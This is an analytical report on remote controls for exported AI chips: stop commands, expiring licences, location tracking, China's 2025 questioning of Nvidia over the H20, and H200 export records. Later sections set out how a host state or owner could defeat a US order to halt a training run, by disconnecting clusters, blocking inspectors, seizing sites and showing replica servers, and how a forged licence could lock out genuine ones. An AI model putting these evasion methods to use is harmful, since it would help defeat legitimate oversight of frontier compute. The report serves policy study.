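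None of the proposals for a halt involves a secret backdoor, which would suit the purpose badly. It couldn't deter an owner who didn't know it existed, and after its first use every other buyer would start looking for one. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted the Chinese allegation without giving an opinion, but several of his readers doubted that a backdoor would work. One wrote that in a data centre that blocks outside connections, a hidden shutdown feature would either do nothing or disable the chip completely. Another said that a chip relying on regular "stay alive" messages would be obvious to its owner. Blog comments are weak evidence, but an owner can block a stop command, and would discover a secret licence as soon as a chip stopped for lack of a renewal.

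### One key for many chips

Reber's second premise is strongest as an objection to expiring licences. Chips usually fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons, so operators can keep running with a few spares. If thousands of chips depend on the same issuing key, they carry a correlated risk, meaning that one event can stop them all. A backup data centre with the same kind of chips would stop too.

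Suppose one regulator licensed five million chips around the world for 30 days at a time, and each chip renewed at the last moment. If the regulator's service went down, about 167,000 chips would stop on the first day, including chips in allied countries as well as those in the country the US government was worried about. Renewing earlier would delay the shutdowns but, as with a single cluster, it would also give a defiant owner more time.

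A thief who stole the issuing key could sign licences for any chip, including smuggled ones, so the immediate effect would be to keep chips running rather than stop them. To replace the key, the regulator would need every owner to install new firmware, because every chip contains the matching public key. If the regulator kept the old key valid in the meantime, the thief's licences would still work, but if it cancelled the old key at once, chips without the new firmware would stop when their current licences ran out.

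A thief who could also get into an owner's network might do worse, by making its chips refuse genuine licences. In Petrie's simplest design, a chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than any it has used, and it may have room to record only 60 licences. A forged licence numbered 60 could use up all that room, and the chip would refuse every genuine licence with a lower number. His later design avoids this attack because the chip generates a new random number for each request.

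Theft of the key is more directly dangerous with a stop command, since whoever has the key can send the command. The attack would reach only connected chips. A hospital's cloud provider would probably be connected, but an owner expecting a halt order would already have unplugged the cluster.

Signing keys do get stolen. In 2023 Chinese hackers used one from Microsoft to forge logins and read the email of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. Microsoft wasn't certain how they got the key.

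Even without a theft, the regulator could misuse the system by refusing to renew an ally's licences during a trade dispute, or an official could threaten to refuse. The ally's government would have to plan for this even if it never happened.

Independent security researchers have been making related objections for decades, mostly about encryption. In 2015 fifteen of them, including Blaze and Schneier, argued against giving governments guaranteed access to encrypted data. They warned that the added complexity would make systems more likely to contain flaws, and that the keys would be an unusually attractive target. Both warnings apply to an expiring licence, but their concern that a stolen key could expose old messages doesn't, because a licence key isn't used to decrypt messages.

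Some of this risk exists already. Nvidia holds the key that signs its firmware, and anyone who stole that key could sign a version that breaks chips, though they would still have to get it installed. An expiring licence adds a new danger, because chips would stop if the regulator did nothing.

### Safeguards for the issuing key

Companies and governments already have standard ways to protect valuable signing keys. One is to split the key into shares and give them to different people or organisations, so that stealing one share is not enough to sign. With modern methods, the holders can sign together without assembling the whole key.

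If there are n shares and a licence needs any k of them, a thief must steal k shares to forge a licence. But the chips stop if enough holders refuse that fewer than k remain, which takes:

n − k + 1

If a licence needs three of five shares, forging one takes three thefts and blocking one takes three refusals. If all five holders must sign, forgery takes five thefts, but a single holder can stop every chip. If one signature is enough, a single theft allows forgery, and the chips stop only if all five holders refuse. The number of thefts needed to forge a licence and the number of refusals needed to block one always add up to one more than the number of shares, so making forgery harder makes a shutdown easier, whether it results from a justified halt, spite or a lost share.

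Requiring several people to approve a decision has the same problem. It makes a stop command harder to misuse, because one angry or corrupt official can't send it alone. But it makes a licence easier to misuse, because anyone whose approval is required can block a renewal. A regulator could avoid this by renewing licences automatically and requiring several approvals to refuse one. A large cluster could need thousands of renewals a day, so people couldn't approve each one anyway. But an automatic system needs constant access to the signing shares, which makes them easier to steal than shares kept in a vault.

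Publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws before millions of chips contain them. Clipper's designers kept its encryption algorithm secret, and its key was split between two agencies, but Blaze's attack worked without either half. Publication protects against that kind of mistake better than a split key does, but it can't show that the chips match the published design. One reader of Schneier's blog suggested that suspicious buyers would grind sample chips down layer by layer and compare them with known good ones. Doing this to a chip as complex as an H100 would take a very well-equipped laboratory. A defiant owner could also learn from the published design exactly what to defeat.

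Outside auditors could check who has access to the key shares, test the backups and examine every refused renewal. Allied governments might reasonably insist on choosing some of the auditors. But an audit covers only the state of the system on the day of the visit, and hackers could break in the following week. Auditors could report an improper refusal, but perhaps only after the chips had stopped.

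The regulator could limit the damage from any one theft by using a separate key for each country or large customer. A thief who stole the key for Abu Dhabi couldn't use it on chips in Japan. But the regulator would have more keys to guard, and Japan would still have no protection from a regulator that holds all of them.

These measures protect mainly against thieves, mistakes and officials who break the rules. They are much less useful to an ally that fears a properly authorised US decision to halt its chips. That ally would want its own share, large enough to renew its licences, but the United States could then no longer halt the ally's chips without the ally's agreement.

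### What Nvidia has done since

Nvidia's position on tracking has changed considerably since Reber's post. Its Fleet Intelligence tool was optional at first. Nvidia then required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia didn't then automatically receive location data from every customer using the tool. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, though TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't specify how audits would verify locations.

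Political pressure probably explains much of the timing of Nvidia's new rule. According to IBTimes UK's *'I Think You Sold Out Your Country'* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips, and returned 11 days later. Nvidia announced the rule the day before he was due to answer questions from House committees. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the scandal had revived efforts in Congress to require location tracking.

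The new rule doesn't strictly contradict Reber, because he never rejected location checks. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification technically feasible. The tool also keeps several features he approved of: the customer installs it, anyone can read its source code, and it only takes readings. But he defended such software on the grounds that it was optional, and a foreign neocloud that wants to stay on good terms with Nvidia now has little choice but to install it. For these customers, Nvidia has moved from the first column of the table above to the second.

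Huang promoted the tool again at the Senate hearing on 3 December. His prepared statement, translated in full in Forbes BiH's *Donosimo kompletan govor koji je šef Nvidije pripremio za saslušanje*, says that Fleet Intelligence helps detect and prevent smuggling. At the hearing he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026).

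Nothing suggests that Nvidia has changed its mind about remote disablement. Huang doesn't mention it in his prepared statement or in his statement to the House two days earlier. Senators may have raised it during three hours of questioning, but no report found up to 4 December describes him accepting a kill switch or an expiring licence. The November measures do raise the standing of the chief security officer, who will now report directly to Huang, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Reber held that position when he wrote the post.

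Nvidia's opposition might not matter much if Congress passed a law. In his House statement, which CBS News published as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, Huang said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's obligation to comply is "unconditional". He was talking about export controls and national security law, and Foster's licence to run would fall under these. Nvidia could lobby against such a bill and warn about its dangers, as Reber did, but refusing to build the mechanism would be awkward after that statement.

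## China's questioning of Nvidia and what followed

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, summoned Nvidia to ask whether anyone could track or turn off an H20 from abroad. Nvidia had made the H20 chip weak enough to export to China. No American law required either function, and the Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction less than three months earlier (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The episode therefore offers some evidence of how a government reacts to chip controls that are only proposals, although China had other reasons to buy fewer American chips.

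### What the regulator alleged

TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) translates most of the CAC's statement. The CAC claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the backdoor risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

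The CAC's claim about lawmakers was accurate, but their bill concerned location and did not require remote disablement. The CAC didn't name the experts, but one could have been Representative Bill Foster. He had said that many existing chips, including Nvidia's, already contained the location technology, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, which relayed a CNBC report. Chipmakers had yet to build the technology for his plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Even if the location technology was mature, that wouldn't show that Nvidia had put it in the H20.

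The CAC cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that all three let officials who find a significant security risk summon a company and order it to fix the problem. A summons isn't a penalty, and the fines Nvidia risked were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products. The CAC took no action against Nvidia beyond the summons at that stage.

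The CAC published no test results with its statement. The most detailed public case came on 9 August in an article from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television. *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?*, by Schneider and Zhang, summarises the article. It listed three ways a backdoor could work. The chip could shut down when a physical condition passed a threshold, someone could alter its startup code, or a software update could introduce a hidden weakness. The article offered no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Its other objections were that the chip was too old to train the largest models and used too much electricity, which are reasons not to buy it even if it is secure.

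Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. It told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", and its security chief published a longer argument against kill switches a few days later. Outsiders can't easily check the denial, but nobody has publicly shown a remote shutdown function in an H20. Proving that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function is close to impossible, so Nvidia couldn't fully provide what the CAC had asked for.

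Nvidia's wording did not rule out location checks, and by December 2025 the company had privately demonstrated software that could perform them. So the CAC was roughly right that the tracking technology was nearly ready.

Chinese officials had another reason for suspicion on 13 August, when Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of high-end chips to catch smugglers. Schneider and Zhang treat this as partial vindication of the Chinese security services. The report supports a general distrust of hardware that passes through American hands, but law enforcement planted the trackers, which weren't a function of Nvidia's chips and couldn't turn anything off.

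### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had sold the H20 in China from late 2023 until the Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025. The summons came soon after the administration reversed that decision in July and Nvidia ordered another 300,000 of the chips from its manufacturer. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expected most of them to sell. In *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), he read the summons mainly as a political signal to a domestic audience and pointed out that Chinese officials had let sales continue.

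Chinese authorities were already discouraging those sales, however. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that they had sent companies notices over the previous few weeks advising against the H20, especially for work related to the government or national security. By the end of the month, Nvidia had reportedly stopped producing the chip. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) attributes this to a Chinese ban on security grounds, which goes further than the notices Bloomberg described. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, still thought the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if restrictions eased.

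In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the US government taking 25 percent. The Commerce Department wrote this into a rule in January 2026. Exporters could apply case by case, each chip had to pass through the United States for testing, and sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

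Nvidia planned to begin with 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips by mid-February, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Chinese officials had meanwhile asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted. The officials were considering import limits that would depend on how many Chinese chips a company also bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

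In January, Chinese customs officers blocked Nvidia's H200 chips from entering the country. Officials also called in technology companies and told them to avoid the chip unless they really needed it. They did not give a reason or say how long the restriction would last. Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200* takes these details from The Guardian, which cites a Financial Times report based on two anonymous sources. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from China, and some of its suppliers stopped making parts.

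The restriction loosened slightly over the summer. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s in May but none had received any, and that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Also in July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had offered Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others limited quotas. Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia, în mijlocul unui* describes an August regulatory filing in which Nvidia blamed its small sales on restrictions by the Chinese government.

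Nvidia ended the trade itself on 17 November 2026. Kress, who was running the company during Jensen Huang's brief absence, told investors that it was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China", a category that includes the H200. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The announcement came five days after Huang's resignation and one day after Commerce restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips, so Nvidia probably wanted to look careful in Washington. Nvidia gave up little by stopping. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, who led the CSET study of chip tracking, told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused to accept the chips.

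### How many chips arrived

Two days after Kress's announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export licensing records that the Commerce Department normally keeps confidential. The records show approved sales, and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear how many of the chips left for China. The exact total in the table comes from *Revealed* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. The article's rounded figures match those in the Reuters report. The last three rows come from anonymous sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

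| What was counted | Number | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies asked to ship to China | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chips that Commerce approved | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| H200s that China might admit | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| H200s received | About 10,000 each for several internet companies | The months before November 2026 |

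The first two rows include both the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Commerce approved all 150,000 chips Tencent requested but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 Alibaba requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

Nvidia's accounts can be used to roughly check how many chips were delivered. It booked $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips in China in the three months to 25 October, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. In the previous quarter, when China first let some in, the share was below 1 percent. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000, which is far too little. CNA's source said that a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out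 at around $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips. Nvidia's own price was probably lower, so the true number could be somewhat higher, but it is much more consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each than with 600,000 chips being delivered.

Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the two people who gave Reuters that figure were wrong. Either way, the licensing records greatly overstate what Chinese companies received. The approvals covered close to 900,000 chips over six months, but for most of that time China received none.

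### Telling the causes apart

Fear of tracking and remote shutdown would reduce Chinese purchases, but so would a policy of helping Chinese chipmakers, an attempt to gain leverage in trade talks, or American export limits. The drop in sales alone is not enough to tell which of these mattered.

The effect of American limits is the easiest to separate from other causes, because the limits changed at known dates. They explain why the H20 was unavailable between April and July 2025 and why Chinese companies couldn't lawfully import Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But they can't explain why hundreds of thousands of American-approved H200s would sit in Hong Kong. American conditions made the H200s more expensive and slower to arrive, but companies still asked to ship 3.4 million of them.

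The companies showed little sign of fearing the chips. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card, for over $35 billion. They wanted the cards mainly for inference, which means running finished models, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The orders may exaggerate demand, since Nvidia warned that it might fill only 5 to 10 percent of them and buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. But a company that believed the CAC's allegation should have avoided these cards too, because Nvidia also designs them and writes their low-level software.

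Chinese companies also rented Nvidia's chips abroad, where an American order to disable them would be much easier to carry out than in China. When the US Commerce Department restricted such rentals in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of leading Chinese models and found traces of training on Blackwell chips, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. Those chips could have been smuggled or rented, and the traces don't show that a whole model was trained on them.

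Fernholz also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. That is more than four times the estimate above, so neither is very reliable. Even the lower one means many Chinese buyers took legal and financial risks to get hardware their own government had called unsafe.

None of this proves that the companies trusted Nvidia. They might have disliked the risk of a kill switch but accepted it because no other chips were good enough. Schneider and Zhang relate that DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. But this does mean that H200 deliveries were missing because officials held the chips back, so the officials' motives are the ones that need explaining.

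The quotas reported in July 2026 are the best evidence of those motives. Officials were willing to allow in some H200s for training AI models, but wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. One would expect this from a government trying to protect its chipmakers without holding back its AI developers, because Chinese chips can handle a lot of inference but are much less suitable for training. Linking import permission to purchases of Chinese chips would have served the same purpose.

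Fear of a shutdown could also lead to such a rule. A training run can restart from a checkpoint, but a service used by millions of people would fail immediately. A government that feared spying or sabotage, by contrast, would probably be most careful with the chips that train its best models. It would also worry about military users, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) mentions that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October. That is a single purchase, and the university may have gotten around its own government's restrictions too.

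The US government had also given China a good economic reason to refuse Nvidia's chips. Trump said that selling the H200 would reduce demand for Chinese chips, and American officials had earlier argued that the H20 would limit Huawei's growth in its home market. A Chinese official who believed these claims would restrict both chips even if an inspection had found them safe.

The theory that China was bargaining is harder to test. The summons came a few days after trade talks in Stockholm, and China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the H20 at all. Schneider and Zhang suggest that criticising the chip let Chinese diplomats avoid treating the American decision as a favour they had to repay. Chen also thought Beijing wanted to look like a buyer that could walk away. But if the H200 restrictions had mainly been a bargaining tactic, officials would presumably have offered to lift them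 in return for something specific. No such offer has become public, and the chips were still in Hong Kong shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials may have made offers privately, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

Support for Chinese chipmakers therefore best explains the H200 record. Distrust probably mattered more in the H20 case, where the notices singled out government and security work and Chen's sources close to the CAC described a future in which the United States disabled Nvidia's chips. Different parts of the government may have wanted different things. Schneider and Zhang argue that the security services dislike foreign technology in general, while the economic ministries saw a chance to help Huawei and perhaps to get lower prices from Nvidia.

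The two motives also overlap. An official can believe that today's H20 has no kill switch and still not want the country to depend on a supplier that Washington could order to build one. Buying Chinese chips is the natural response to that fear, and to outsiders it looks the same as industrial policy. Proof that a particular chip has no kill switch would not change this official's mind.

### China's response as tracking became real

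China's public statements moved away from tracking in 2026, even as the Chip Security Act advanced and Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that tracking was not its main objection. In April the commerce ministry warned against a group of export control bills in the House, but People's Daily Online's summary, in *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026), names only the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. In July, when news broke that the Chip Security Act would join the Senate's defence bill, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington complained about damage to global supply chains. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes nothing from the spokesperson about location tracking or backdoors.

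Two searches of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no official Chinese comment on Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia had made the tool mandatory for foreign neoclouds only days earlier, so a response may still come. But the tool had been public for a year by then, and it does part of what the CAC said worried it.

Chinese officials reacted much more strongly to losing access. On 17 November the foreign ministry called the new American export rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the limits on renting chips abroad. The government evidently doesn't consider American chips too dangerous to use, since it protested when Chinese companies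 could no longer rent them. Some of this reaction is routine, because China objects to nearly every new American export control.

The summons may have worked quickly. Schneider and Zhang thought the security services wanted to push Nvidia into fighting the bills in Washington, and Nvidia publicly attacked kill switches within days. If so, the CAC gained a powerful opponent of chip controls inside the United States without publishing any evidence or opening a formal review.

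A proposal for remote disablement can therefore provoke foreign governments long before any chip contains the mechanism. The bill pending in July 2025 was about location, but the CAC mentioned tracking and remote shutdown in the same sentence. American officials who only want to locate chips may still face objections to remote shutdown, and those who do want a shutdown power should expect foreign governments to react to the first serious bill. It is impossible to estimate the lost sales from China's example, because Beijing would probably have limited imports of the H200 anyway.

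## What a host state could do to keep the chips running

China could respond to the idea of a kill switch by importing fewer chips. But if a country already had a large cluster, its own police, courts and power company could reach the machines, while American officials couldn't. Whether a halt order worked would then depend heavily on what that country's government did.

Suppose the Abu Dhabi run has 60 days of training left when Washington orders it to stop, and its operators refuse. The cluster has 100,000 chips and no spares. Any licences last 30 days, with renewals spread evenly.

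### One order and three hosts

If the Emirati government cooperated, it could stop the run the same day by sending police into the building or telling the utility to cut the power, so it would hardly need controls on the chips. Location checks would help the police confirm that nobody had already moved machines elsewhere. A stop command might save a few hours. Licences would act more slowly than the police but would prevent anyone from restarting the machines at another site a month later.

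Host governments sometimes help the US enforce its chip controls. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department checked a Megaspeed site with Singaporean authorities in June 2025, and that agents interviewed Alice Huang, the executive at the centre of the case. But Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and didn't put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. Those officials were collecting evidence of smuggling, so they would presumably move faster in an emergency.

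A government that wanted to avoid an open confrontation could delay. It could ask for evidence, announce a review and let the owner challenge the order in a local court. If the chips had only location checks, training would continue during the delay, and the model would be finished after 60 days. A stop command would work only if Washington sent it before the operator cut the outside connection, and a public argument would give the operator plenty of warning.

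With expiring licences, delay would hurt the owner instead. The chips would keep stopping during the legal talks, and the owner would get at most 15 full-cluster days, a quarter of what the run needed. The host would then have to ask American officials for renewals, perhaps by pointing out that hospitals or ministries used the same building. If the officials granted every chip one more 30-day licence during the talks as a goodwill gesture, the run would get three quarters of the way to completion.

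In the third case, the government sends in soldiers and replaces the American operators. The chips stop replying to the landmark servers, and a stop command can't reach them. Licences would still run out, so the host could run the full cluster for about 15 days before it had to defeat the licence check. It would also need people who could continue OpenAI's run, and OpenAI's engineers might leave or refuse to help. The UAE's own AI developers, who have released the Falcon series of models since 2023, might find it easier to start a new run on the captured chips, but this would take months and so depend even more on defeating the licence check.

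| Host | Location checks alone | Stop command | Expiring licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Police or the utility stop the run | Stops the run within seconds, if the chips are connected | Police stop the run; licences prevent a later restart |
| Delays for 60 days | The run finishes | The run finishes if the operator disconnects first | A quarter of the remaining work gets done, unless Washington grants renewals |
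| Takes control | Replies stop and the run can continue | The host blocks the command | A quarter of the remaining work gets done, unless engineers defeat the check |

### What the Gulf agreements let Washington see or stop

The agreements behind Stargate UAE mostly concern who may use the chips. When the White House announced the deal in May 2025, it said the UAE had promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect against diversion. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. According to official announcements, the campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, with checks on customers' identities.

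In November 2025 Commerce approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi company. It made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would oversee. The November 2026 rule takes a similar approach in Southeast Asia and Brazil, where companies headquartered in the US don't need the new licence if they meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk.

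Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 shows how such terms could work in a dispute. The companies gave both governments binding security assurances. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London instead of relying on Emirati courts. However, arbitration usually takes months or years and results in a payment.

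These terms let Washington see roughly who is using the chips and whether any are missing, and they give it grounds to withhold the next shipment. The public announcements don't mention a right to end a training run or disable a chip, though a confidential licence condition could include one. The requirement for American operators is probably the most useful term in an emergency, because Washington can give them orders directly, but it would stop being useful once the host removed the operators from the site.

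### Options before a crisis

In December 2021 the Emirati government suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, and an official gave "sovereign operational restrictions" as one of the reasons. Ansari expects many countries to object to remote disablement on similar grounds, because it would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else. Proposals for AI treaties often use the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but Ansari notes that the agency works with its members' consent and can't switch off their nuclear facilities remotely.

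A host could ban data centres from sending readings abroad, which would end Fleet Intelligence and most other remote location checks. Some existing laws come close to such a ban. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would conflict with European or national law. Either law might cover a list of serial numbers and reply times, though neither was a response to chip tracking. If the chips needed licences that expire, the host would have to exempt renewal requests from the ban.

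A buyer could also demand chips without such controls and inspect them before use. Since April 2025 India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware and source code to government laboratories. In October 2025 Chinese customs teams began inspecting data-centre hardware at major ports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. They were mainly looking for smuggled chips, but a state with laboratories and authority over its ports could also look for hidden switches. If American law required the controls, Nvidia couldn't agree to remove them, and the buyer would have to accept them or look for another supplier.

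Sharing the issuing key is conjecture, since no AI chip yet depends on one. Britain and the United States had a comparable arrangement for the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963. Launching them required both a British and an American officer, so either government could prevent a launch. A host that fears a shutdown would instead want its own signature to be enough to keep the chips running.

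Buying from several suppliers would help only if they answered to different governments. G42 has bought a lot of hardware from Cerebras, but Cerebras and Nvidia are both American companies, so the US government could order both to disable their chips. Chinese chips would keep running, but engineers would struggle to combine them with Nvidia's in one training run, and the UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

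The cheapest preparation might be to negotiate longer licences and a few spare licences for each chip. The Emirati government could justify this by citing the risk that Iranian missiles would cut the network, and American negotiators would find it hard to tell whether it had another reason. This too is conjecture, but two spare licences per chip would let the run in the example finish.

### Once the order has arrived

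The quickest response would be to cut the site's outside connections. The Emirati state controls both of the country's main telecoms companies, so it could probably do this within hours, even if the operator wanted to stay online. Many governments have ordered internet shutdowns during protests or elections, though none is known to have disconnected a data centre to protect a training run.

The host could also refuse to admit American inspectors, who need its consent to work on its territory. Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can begin adding that company to its Unverified List, which makes further exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. The two periods total 120 days, about the length of a four-month training run.

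Some governments have forbidden companies on their soil to obey American orders. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop American subsidiaries in Europe, and European companies that used American technology, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, a close ally, used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid several companies to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had already built. Washington cut the subsidiary off from American exports, but Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

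The EU has had a blocking law, which forbids companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, since 1996, and China adopted similar rules in 2021. The European law covers only listed American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and many companies comply with them anyway because they fear losing access to the American market. The UAE has no well-known equivalent, but its government could impose a similar ban by decree. Engineers in Abu Dhabi might then have to choose between breaking Emirati law and breaking American law, and Emirati police could arrest them more easily than American authorities could.

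Local staff may disregard orders from abroad even without a law telling them to. In October 2025, during a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, the company's Chinese unit told employees they could ignore instructions from outside China unless local management approved them. Local managers at Stargate UAE's operators could likewise ignore orders from headquarters in the United States.

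A host state could go further and seize the site. Russia did something similar in March 2022, when Western companies cancelled leases on hundreds of planes and Bermuda, where many of them were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates. Russia passed a law that let its airlines register the planes at home, and the airlines kept flying them there. The planes could physically fly without valid certificates, so the case is better evidence about revoking an export licence than about chips that stop working when a signed file expires.

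The Emirati constitution lets the state take private property for the public benefit if it pays fair compensation. The state might not need to take the chips, because Sheikh Tahnoun already controls G42, so seizing the site might mainly mean removing the Americans. Nvidia says it doesn't provide service or support for diverted computers (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions*). It would presumably refuse to support a seized cluster too, but the loss of support would take effect too slowly to matter for this run.

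### Dummy servers and unopened boxes

Most of the evidence on how owners deceive inspectors comes from smuggling. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed large numbers on to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of replica servers for inspectors, including at an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and then reused some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. A Super Micro consultant has since pleaded guilty, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*.

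Nvidia's inspectors didn't get to see everything at Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* says they reported no evidence of diversion, though some equipment was still in boxes. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that Huang told the Senate his staff got the impression Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then stopped sales to Megaspeed. Huang said that Nvidia still hadn't found proof that the company smuggled chips. Megaspeed lost future deliveries by refusing the inspection, but it kept the chips it already had.

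Some of these failures are due as much to weak inspection as to clever deception. GZERO Media notes that the checks often fall to local salespeople, who have an incentive to complete the sale. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing from Huang and Teter that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026).

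An owner who defies a halt has to convince inspectors that working machines are idle, whereas a smuggler has to hide that machines are missing. A large cluster's power use and heat are hard to hide, so a host that wanted training to continue would probably refuse the inspection or move the machines. If it moved them, it could show inspectors replicas, as the smugglers allegedly did, while the real servers ran elsewhere.

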